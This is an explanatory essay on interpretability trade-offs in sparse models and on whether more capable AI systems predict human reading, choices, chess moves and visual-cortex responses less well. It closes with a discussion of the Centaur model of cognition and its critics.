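When Gao and colleagues keep a model's total size fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller but also makes it worse at predicting code. This is a trade-off between interpretability and task performance, measured within one kind of model.

The trade-off becomes milder as models grow. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to interpret, because training has more ways to arrange the same number of connections and each neuron has fewer of them. A researcher can therefore make up for lost ability by widening the network, at least over the range Gao and colleagues tested. They haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

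A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $10,000 to train, its sparse equivalent would cost between $1 million and $10 million. Better software for sparse arithmetic and training methods that leave fewer neurons permanently inactive could narrow this gap. But Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to look for the same kinds of circuit in larger dense models.

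They also mention the less comfortable possibility that capable models may do complex tasks in ways no simple description captures. In that case, even unlimited computing power would not produce a readable model. The 20 tasks can't settle this, because all of them have short solutions that a programmer could write down.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights, testing whether a person can explain what each one does. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers passed its tests, while the weights of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, did much worse. The extra computing therefore provides a kind of interpretability, down to individual connections, that dense models lack.

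### Replacing parts of an ordinary model

Most researchers can't afford to train a sparse version of a large model, so many translate parts of a dense one instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the activity at one point in a model as a combination of a few features from a long list, then reconstructs the original activity from those features. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or a city in France. A transcoder does something similar for a layer's computation, using a few features to predict the layer's output from its input.

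A replacement test measures how much such a translation misses. The researcher replaces the original activity or layer with the reconstruction and runs the model on ordinary text. The increase in the model's loss is the performance that the features fail to account for.

Early results were discouraging. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers passed the activity at one layer of GPT-4 through an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the neuron layers throughout an 18-layer model with transcoders. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

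Replacing every layer is a much harder test than replacing one, because errors build up. If replacing each of 18 layers independently left the model's first choice unchanged 96% of the time, that choice would survive all 18 replacements only 48% of the time. Researchers can restore the lost performance by adding back whatever the features missed, but that part of the model then remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues also worry that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researcher's choice of features as well as the model's own workings.

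Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activity of each into the other's terms. During training, they ran mixtures of the two models and adjusted the sparse one until the mixtures behaved like the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, and two successful edits are far from a full translation of even a small model.

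### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Explaining a model through its own neurons would not reduce its performance, because the model would stay unchanged, but people would need to be able to read the neurons. Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge part of this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and used this to build a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons, without training a substitute that might distort the model.

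If this finding holds widely, researchers may have overestimated some of the trade-offs of interpretability. Sparse training and learned features both produce simpler units but require more computing or reduce performance, and dense models may already have usable units. A short list of active neurons only helps if a person can tell what each one does. Sparse models are still useful, because a readable neuron can have unreadable connections. The study of individual weights found that sparse and dense models differ in this way.

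Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from enough to explain how a model reaches an answer. A researcher who had labelled the bracket detectors in Gao and colleagues' model would know that it detects opening brackets but not that it averages them, and so could not have predicted that it fails on long lists. Discovering the averaging required examining the connections and attention heads as well as the neurons.

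Even when most neurons are readable, most computations can still be partly obscure. Suppose 90% of neurons are readable, the unreadable ones are scattered at random, and a typical computation passes through 20 neurons. The chance that all 20 are readable is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Circuit tracing of the kind Arora and colleagues propose could establish whether the unreadable neurons matter for a given answer.

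## When better task performance makes a worse model of people

A model can also get worse at describing people because it gets better at the task. People hurry, forget and overlook things, and a model of them should reproduce these limits along with their abilities. On the two-armed bandit, the model earned more reward when its sensitivity β was raised, but it behaved less like the participants. Researchers have found similar conflicts in much larger systems that predict text, play chess or recognise objects, although in each field some kinds of skill make a model more like people.

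### Predicting how long people look at a word

People read unexpected words more slowly. Psychologists measure this with cameras that track how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, or by having the reader press a key to reveal each word and timing the presses. To say how unexpected a word was, they use a language model. The word's surprisal is

surprisal = −log2 P(word given the words before it)

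and its unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Reading time rises roughly in a straight line with surprisal.

To test a language model, researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as each word's length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisals and see how much the log-likelihood of the reading times improves. They usually include the previous word's surprisal too, because a difficult word often slows the reader on the next one. They measure the model's skill separately, by its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of its average surprisal. A model with a perplexity of 30 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words, so lower is better.

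At first, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared over two dozen models, trained on up to 42 million tokens, on three sets of reading times. Models with lower perplexity generally fitted the reading times better. But two results cast doubt on whether a deeper grasp of language was responsible. On some data, n-gram models, which use only the last few words to predict the next one, did as well as neural networks with half their perplexity. And scores on 34 grammar tests had no significant relationship with the fit to reading times after controlling for perplexity.

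Larger models then reversed the trend. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against human reading times. These came from 181 people reading stories at their own pace and 10 people reading newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. In every family, each increase in model size worsened the fit to both datasets.

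These findings are compatible because a model's fit to reading times first rises and then falls during training. Oh and Schuler later tracked this fit in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. As Michaelov and Levy (2026) recount in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, the fit peaked at about two billion tokens and then declined. The models from 2020 had trained on far less text than that, so their fit was still improving.

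### Rare words and word pairs

Oh, Schuler and a colleague traced much of the decline to rare words, which large models predict better than readers do. Suppose a rare word appears in a newspaper article, and a small and a large model give it these invented probabilities:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare word | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 10 bits | 4.3 bits |
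| Extra reading time at 3 ms per bit | 30 ms | 13 ms |

If readers slow down by 30 ms, the small model is right and the large model's prediction is 17 ms too short. The large model still predicts the text better. It has learned from a vast amount of writing that this word is quite likely here, but most readers haven't.

A regression can partly correct for this by assigning more milliseconds to each bit, but the correction causes errors on other words. Suppose both models give "and" a surprisal of 2 bits, and readers spend an extra 6 ms on it. If the regression can change only the number of milliseconds per bit, the best value for the large model is about 6.3. It then predicts 27 ms for the rare word, which is nearly right, but 12.5 ms for "and", which is twice the true figure. Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error in real data, where larger models led to predictions that were too short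 for nouns, adjectives and names, and too long for function words such as conjunctions.

Another possible explanation was that large models had memorised the stories and articles used in the reading experiments, since many of these texts are online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this by training models of three sizes on 21 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the reading texts. The larger models still fitted all five datasets worse. Deliberately training the models on the reading texts made the fit decline more steeply with size. Memorisation could therefore exaggerate the effect, but it isn't the cause.

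Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mainly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They took models at many stages of training and measured how closely the models' surprisals matched word-pair statistics and how closely they matched reading times. The two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 for the time readers spend on a word before first leaving it. This held in each of three model families and two eye-tracking datasets.

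They also calculated surprisals directly from counts of word pairs in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Larger collections did not make these surprisals fit reading times any worse. This suggests that the fit declines because models learn more complicated patterns from the additional data, not because of the amount of data itself.

Readers might rely on such simple statistics because of the timing of eye movements. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 ms, and the brain needs at least 110 ms of that to prepare the movement to the next word. Michaelov and Levy calculate that this preparation must begin within about 450 ms of the eyes landing on the *previous* word. The brain responses associated with fitting that previous word into the sentence mostly come later. So the eyes often have to move before the reader has fully understood the context, though the reader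 may already have identified the last word or two.

Experiments that restrict a model's use of context support this account. Several groups have given models limits like a human reader's by shortening the text they can use, reducing their memory or making them favour recent words. These changes improved the models' fit to reading times.

### Evidence that larger models are still human-like

Better language models can predict some human responses better and others worse, so a single score for human-likeness would hide the difference. About 300 to 500 ms after a person sees a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400, which is larger for unexpected words. Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2026 that better language models predict the N400 better, even though they predict reading times worse.

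Large models may also contain human-like predictions that do not appear in their output. Researchers can apply a transformer's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Large Language Models Are Human-like Internally* (Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) used this technique and found that the internal layers of large models fitted reading times at least as well as small models did. Earlier layers better matched fast eye movements, and later layers better matched slower responses such as the N400.

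This finding weakens the claim that large models are unlike people at every layer. It is also consistent with Michaelov and Levy's account, since the early layers could hold the shallow predictions that guide the eyes while later layers refine them. But larger models usually have more layers, which gives a researcher more chances to find one that fits the data. The result would be more convincing if researchers chose the layer using one set of readers and tested it on another, or used a theory to choose the layer in advance.

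Results from brain imaging are also mixed. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used the same 17 models to predict activity in the brain's language areas, measured through changes in blood oxygen. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories and the other from people reading short passages. In both, surprisals from larger models fitted the data worse. The trend was less regular than for reading times, and in the second dataset it was no longer significant when they averaged the responses across people.

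Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported the opposite in 2021, that larger models fitted brain activity better. A language model represents each word internally as a list of numbers, and they used a regression to predict brain activity from the whole list instead of from surprisal alone. But larger models also have longer lists, which give the regression more ways to fit the data.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) separated these explanations by comparing each trained model with an untrained copy with random weights. The vectors ranged from 512 to 5,120 numbers in length. On four of the five datasets, even among untrained models, larger ones predicted reading times or brain activity better. The benefit of training, measured by subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's, shrank as model size increased. The decline was significant in 14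 of 20 tests, and on most datasets the benefit disappeared at a few billion parameters.

Larger trained models still made better predictions overall in most of these tests, so the comparison doesn't show that their internal representations are less like people's. But it removes much of the reason to attribute the improvement to their skill with language.

The decline in fit to reading times isn't universal either. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them against data from people reading three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal improved the log-likelihood of the total time spent on each word. The datasets differ in size, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

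| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model fitted best for the novel and worst for the encyclopaedia passages. Zhu and colleagues then tested Michaelov and Levy's explanation. As the largest model trained, its surprisals moved away from simple word statistics by the same amount for the novel as for the news reports. But its fit to total reading time fell only 3% from its best on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. A model can therefore move away from these statistics without becoming much worse at predicting reading times.

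Genre might explain the difference, but the study had only one novel, so something else about that dataset could be responsible. Genre is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because Oh and colleagues found the usual decline in data from people reading an Agatha Christie novel in English.

### Training a model to be a good assistant

A chatbot starts as a base model, which learns only to predict text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, reason towards correct answers or handle images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects how well a model predicts people's behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments written out as text, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. It is 3.5 times as large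 as its predecessor, Psych-101.

Each transcript contains the instructions and what the participant saw and did. In one experiment, people press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another key if it isn't. The model has to predict each press, including mistakes, such as when one participant pressed the "not a word" key for "seaplane".

A model that answers such questions correctly can predict people's answers poorly. Suppose people make mistakes on 20% of trials. A model that always gives the correct key a probability of 0.8 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50. An overconfident model that gives it 0.95 scores 0.64, which is worse.

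Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with their post-trained versions. They expressed the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Post-training worsened the fit to human behavior by 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained on images. By convention, even a d of 0.2 is small, but the base model fit better in almost every comparison. The effect appeared in every area of psychology they examined and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

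Binz and colleagues found that after post-training, models' most probable answer matched the human response less often. Overconfidence of the kind in the example can't fully explain this, because greater certainty alone wouldn't change which answer is most probable. They suggest that base models pick up human biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

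Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, in the form of an interview before each transcript hardly improved the model's predictions. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. A model can produce answers that look right for a group without getting better at predicting a particular member of it.

The gap between a Qwen base model and its instruction-following version has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in the second to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5. But the base models became better at predicting people over the same generations.

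That improvement is hard to reconcile with a general law that skill makes models less human-like. Newer base models are also better at predicting text, so here skill at one task improved the fit to human behaviour. Training towards a different goal reduced the fit, while training towards human choices improved it. Centaur, which learned from people's responses in Psych-101, fitted new experiments better than its base model by an average of 0.28.

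The contrast with reading times probably comes from what each test requires. A model predicting choices in an experiment has to interpret the instructions and keep track of what has happened so far, which a more capable model should do better. Predicting how long someone's eyes rest on a word instead requires reproducing a fast response that uses little of the context.

### Chess players and chess engines

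Chess allows a more direct comparison, because websites record millions of human games along with each player's rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often three programs choose the move a person played. Stockfish is an engine that searches through possible continuations, and Leela is a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Maia uses a network design similar to Leela's but learned to predict moves in human games. Each of its nine versions was trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength.

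| Program | Human moves predicted, for the rating group it predicted best |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 5 moves ahead | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% |

Each "move" in the table is a move by one player.

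Greater skill can make a chess engine better at predicting people. The strongest Leela predicted people far better than the weakest, and the strongest Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players better than any weaker Stockfish did. People often choose good moves, and some positions have an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. A program that misses such moves will mispredict most players.

But strength alone helped the engines predict people's moves only up to a point. Websites commonly weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it can look, so that ordinary players have a chance against it. This made its results more like a weak player's, but not its moves. Maia did better because it learned which good moves people miss and which bad ones tempt them. It predicted even serious mistakes better than Leela did. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the level it had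 trained on.

Searching ahead, which is essential to an engine's strength, made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's moves. The effect depends on how the program searches. A later model, Allie, predicted 55.9% of human moves on its own test positions when it used a search that adapts to the position, compared with 55.7% without search.

Maia's successors improved partly by using information that a perfect player would hardly need. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, but people follow plans and run short of time. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses the clock and the earlier moves and predicts 55.2% of human moves, compared with 47.6% for a version that uses only the position.

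*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent positions helped its model, Maia-3. The model predicted 57.1% of human moves on the positions used to test Allie. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

Monroe and colleagues used the same network design in Leela, which added more than 100 points to the engine's rating. That is enough to raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 64%. Versions of Leela with the new network beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and task performance "need not be opposing goals".

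Their result shows that one design can serve both purposes, but not that one trained network can serve both at once. Maia-3 learned from human games and the new Leela network from games the engine played against itself, so they have different weights and choose different moves. A program can't predict a person's bad move and choose a better one in the same answer.

A single network can, however, contain what it needs for both answers. Maia-2, an earlier model, takes a player's rating as an input and changes its predictions accordingly. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time,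 and changing the rating hardly affected their accuracy, so when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat, it usually still represents the threat.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move. On held-out positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14% to 83%. The network therefore had the information needed for strong play even when it imitated a weak player. A real beginner may never have noticed the threat, so Maia-2 can predict a beginner's mistake without reproducing its cause.

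### Networks that see and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists once had good reason to expect that better computer vision would produce better models of the brain. In 2013 and 2014, Dan Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects contained units that responded to pictures much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual system. The more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. A network trained only to recognise objects even predicted them better than one trained directly on the neural recordings.

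This pattern did not hold for later networks. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings of neurons in two monkeys. For each neuron, they found the combination of a network's units that best matched its responses to some pictures, then used that combination to predict its responses to others. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses less well. Many of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded mainly to faces, objects and things associated with faces.

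The result might not hold for the rest of the visual system, because the recordings covered only 14 pictures per monkey and the researchers had chosen areas that respond strongly to faces. But *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same pattern in other recordings. Networks fit the inferotemporal cortex better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. At the peak, they accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. A 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than a small 2019 network.

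However, Linsley, Feng and Serre also describe repeated findings that more accurate networks agree more with people about what a picture shows, and that even their patterns of mistakes have become more like people's. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained and tested more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their fit to behaviour kept improving, while their fit to neurons levelled off but did not clearly fall. Size alone may therefore not explain the decline in the other studies, whose networks also differed in design and training.

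The conflict also weakens when researchers train networks to use the same parts of a picture as people. Players of an online game had marked the regions that helped them recognise objects in about 200,000 pictures. The 2023 study trained six networks to recognise objects while penalising them for relying on different regions. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the other networks did, without the usual loss of accuracy. High accuracy doesn't require a network to process pictures differently from a primate, though ordinary training does nothing to encourage the similarity.

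### Whether capable systems should converge

Some researchers expect capable systems to become more like the brain. The philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins argue in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024) that a harder task has fewer possible solutions. Many programs can tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer can recognise a dog from any angle, in any light and partly hidden behind a fence. If evolution and engineers have both solved such a task, their solutions are likely to have something in common. Newell and colleagues had reasoned similarly about the Logic Theorist.

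The early results in vision and reading support this view. Networks that could barely recognise objects were poor models of the visual cortex, and language models that could barely predict text were poor models of readers. Both matched people or monkeys more closely as they learned their tasks. The improvement of base models on Psych-201 also supports this view.

The argument is weaker for tasks that go beyond human ability. Making a task harder reduces the number of systems that can do it, but at some point people can't do it either. No reader can predict rare words as well as a model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the reader's way of predicting words isn't among the solutions that remain at that level. Further training then has no particular tendency to make the model more like a reader.

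Cao and Yamins could reply that these are the wrong tasks. A network can gain its last few points on ImageNet by using backgrounds or watermarks, which don't help an animal find food or avoid predators. The brain also has to learn from limited experience, respond quickly and use little energy. Adding these demands would make a task harder in a different way, and its solutions might resemble the brain more closely. Some language models fit reading times better when they have less context, which is consistent with this reply.

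The reply makes the argument more plausible but less useful as a prediction. Researchers would have to know which demands shaped the brain before they could tell whether a harder task would produce a more brain-like network. If they add demands only after a network fails to resemble the brain, no result could count against the argument.

Chess illustrates how different two strong solutions can be. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela they tested chose the same move only 47% of the time. Leela agreed more often, 63%, with a version of Maia trained to imitate players rated about 1900, which is much weaker than Leela but uses a similar network. Some of the disagreement between the engines must come from positions with several equally good moves. Still, if skill alone made systems converge, the two engines should agree with each other more than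 either agrees with an imitation of an amateur.

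## Accurate prediction without the human mechanism

Stockfish and Leela choose moves differently from people, which isn't very surprising because they were built to win. A model trained on people's choices has a better chance of learning how people make them. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a language model that predicts behaviour in psychology experiments better than most of the cognitive models designed for those experiments. Its critics argue that it does this without anything like human cognition.

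### How Centaur learned

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 experiments as text to make a dataset called Psych-101, which contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. A bandit transcript, for example, begins with instructions to choose between two slot machines and then lists every press and the points it earned. Other experiments involve gambles, memory tests or guessing the weather from tarot cards.

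Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive, so the researchers left them fixed and trained small additions called adapters. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. With an adapter, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL1L2

L1 and L2 are much smaller matrices than W, and α scales the adapter's effect. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers, while L1 (8,000 by 8) and L2 (8 by 8,000) together contain 128,000, or 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the adapters had about 105 million parameters, 0.15% of Llama's size.

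Training penalised errors only on the human responses, not on the instructions or descriptions around them. It went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.64 would score 0.44, and one that always gave it 0.57 would score 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments in which the researchers compared them.

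Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, but in this comparison one set of parameters had to serve everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the traditional models at a disadvantage. Centaur had no advance information about the new participants either, but its input includes everything a person has done so far in the session, so its predictions can adjust to somebody who rarely switches buttons. A learning rule with a fixed learning rate and sensitivity can't adjust this way. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from adapting to individuals rather than from a better account of how people learn.

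The researchers also tested the model on experiments that were not in the training data. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which a person picks a vehicle, arrives at one of two places and then chooses where to look for treasure. The vehicles were spaceships in Psych-101 and magic carpets in the new version. Another experiment was a bandit task with three options, and a third used logic questions based on a law school admission test.

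| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive model's 0.98 on the three-armed bandit is only a little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Its parameters came from a two-armed bandit experiment and transferred badly. The 0.56 gap between it and Centaur is therefore a poor measure of how well a model built for the task could do. Llama's scores are a fairer baseline on new tasks, and Centaur did better than Llama on all of them.

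Centaur also helped predict response times and brain activity. People take longer over choices they find uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty tracked response times more closely than that of Llama or the cognitive models. In brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Binz and colleagues could predict activity better from Centaur's internal representations than from Llama's.

They present this as a first step towards the unified theory Newell wanted, and say the next step is to translate Centaur into such a theory. According to Orr and colleagues, an early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published version tempered. In a New York Times story by Zimmer (2025), Marcel Binz accepted that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories.

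### A model that rules nothing out

Orr and colleagues think the translation can't begin, because a theory of cognition consists of mechanisms and Centaur doesn't specify any, which leaves nothing to unify. They think Centaur leads away from Newell's goal and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

They also object that Centaur could fit almost any patterned data, including data no human would produce. Every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, or recalling an event more easily as time passes. If people did behave that way, the theories would be wrong, but a network like Centaur could learn the pattern. The classic learning rule, by contrast, can fail in an informative way, as it did with Dezfouli and colleagues' participants.

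Binz and colleagues did find behaviour that Centaur fails to predict. In one experiment, people watched others play simple economic games and tried to guess their next moves. They did well when the players were human and badly when the moves came from an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. But Centaur had already been trained on human data, so this result doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what the same method would have produced from other data.

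They also complain that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. This matters less than it sounds, because the base parameters stayed fixed and a model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on new participants.

The dispute extends to Newell's twelve criteria for theories of the mind. Centaur's developers say it is the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues reply that this confuses the training process with its product. One criterion is learning from the environment, but Centaur's weights don't change once training ends. Another is operating in real time, but nothing in Centaur determines how long a mental step, such as holding back a response, should take.

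Because Centaur works from text, it is also hard to say which human ability a good score on the transcripts reflects. In a go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another, usually under time pressure. Centaur receives a written description of this, and nobody has tested whether people given the written version behave as they do in the original task.

### Remembering 256 digits

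In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) call Psych-101 a valuable resource but argue that nobody had tested Centaur severely. A severe test is one that a wrong model would probably fail. Predicting the next choice in an ordinary session isn't a very severe test, because many different models can do it quite well.

They therefore made simple changes to Centaur's experiments and gave it absurd instructions, and got behaviour they call wildly implausible. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes two of the results from a news story in *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. It could also be prompted to respond in one millisecond, far too fast for a person to see a signal and move a finger.

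The digit result is more informative. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, and Centaur predicted people's answers in it better than the cognitive model did, but without having the limit that causes human errors. A transformer can read every earlier digit directly from its input, so it doesn't need a memory that fills up or fades. It can learn how often people fail on lists of the usual lengths and still recite much longer lists. The difference between Centaur and people appeared only under overload, as with Simon's bridge.

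The one-millisecond response is weaker evidence, because any reaction time Centaur gives is just a number in its text output. It still suggests that nothing in the model prevents answers that would be impossible for a human.

Centaur's failures in these tests are a more serious problem for it as a model of cognition than as a forecasting tool, since limited memory is among the most basic facts a model of cognition should contain. One could reasonably defend a forecasting tool by replying that every model fails somewhere and that these tests lie far outside what Centaur was trained for. Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur had behaved like a person in these tests, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned about why people behave that way.

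### Predicting a choice and playing the game

When researchers score a model's predictions, they give it the person's real history before every trial. If the model makes a mistake on trial 20, it still gets the correct history for trial 21. When a model does the task alone, its history consists of its own choices, so small errors can add up.

Suppose someone repeats the previous press on 90% of trials and switches only when the payoffs get worse. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 0.9 scores 0.33, much better than the 0.69 of a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5. When it makes its own choices, the first model also switches on 10% of trials, but at random, regardless of the payoffs.

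In the first task Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. People in such tasks switch to the better machine within several trials. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone it switched only weakly. In some runs it chose the same machine to the end, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Llama played more sensibly. The choices used to score predictions in this task came from the standard learning rule, not from people, so only Centaur's failure to switch properly is much evidence of how human its play is.

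The results of their second task conflicted with the original paper. In the horizon task, a person makes four instructed choices on a two-armed bandit and then either one free choice or six. With six choices left, people are more willing to try the option that looks worse, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play this task on its own. It averaged 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better option as fewer trials remained. Unlike people, it didn't behave differently in short and long games, and its good choices didn't become more frequent.

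The two sets of results are partly compatible, because a model can match people's average reward without matching their sequence of choices. The findings about exploration are harder to reconcile, and I would not rely on Centaur's exploration until someone has done so.

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and must notice when it changes. The test was not in Centaur's training data. A specialised cognitive model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them, while Centaur made far more mistakes than people do.

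These failures matter for the proposal to use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. Namazova and colleagues don't require such a simulator to explain anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful even though it doesn't model how they fold. But a simulator has to generate realistic behaviour by itself, and predicting the next choice accurately doesn't establish that it can.

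### Choice histories and ignored instructions

Two other groups looked for shortcuts, regularities that let a model predict well without using information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated past choices from task information. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even without a description of the task, and it did worse on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from how people's choices depend on their earlier ones.

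Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn which leafy or branchy trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding changed the input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
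- They replaced the instructions with a command to answer J every time, whatever came before or after.

With only the choices left in the text, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. In the other two conditions, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. They also report that it did best with the original text on every task, so the missing information did improve its performance.

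The command to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript after it shows a participant pressing both keys, trial after trial. Anyone predicting this participant's choices should conclude that the participant isn't following the command, and disregard it. Centaur learned to predict people, and obeying the command would have made its predictions less accurate.

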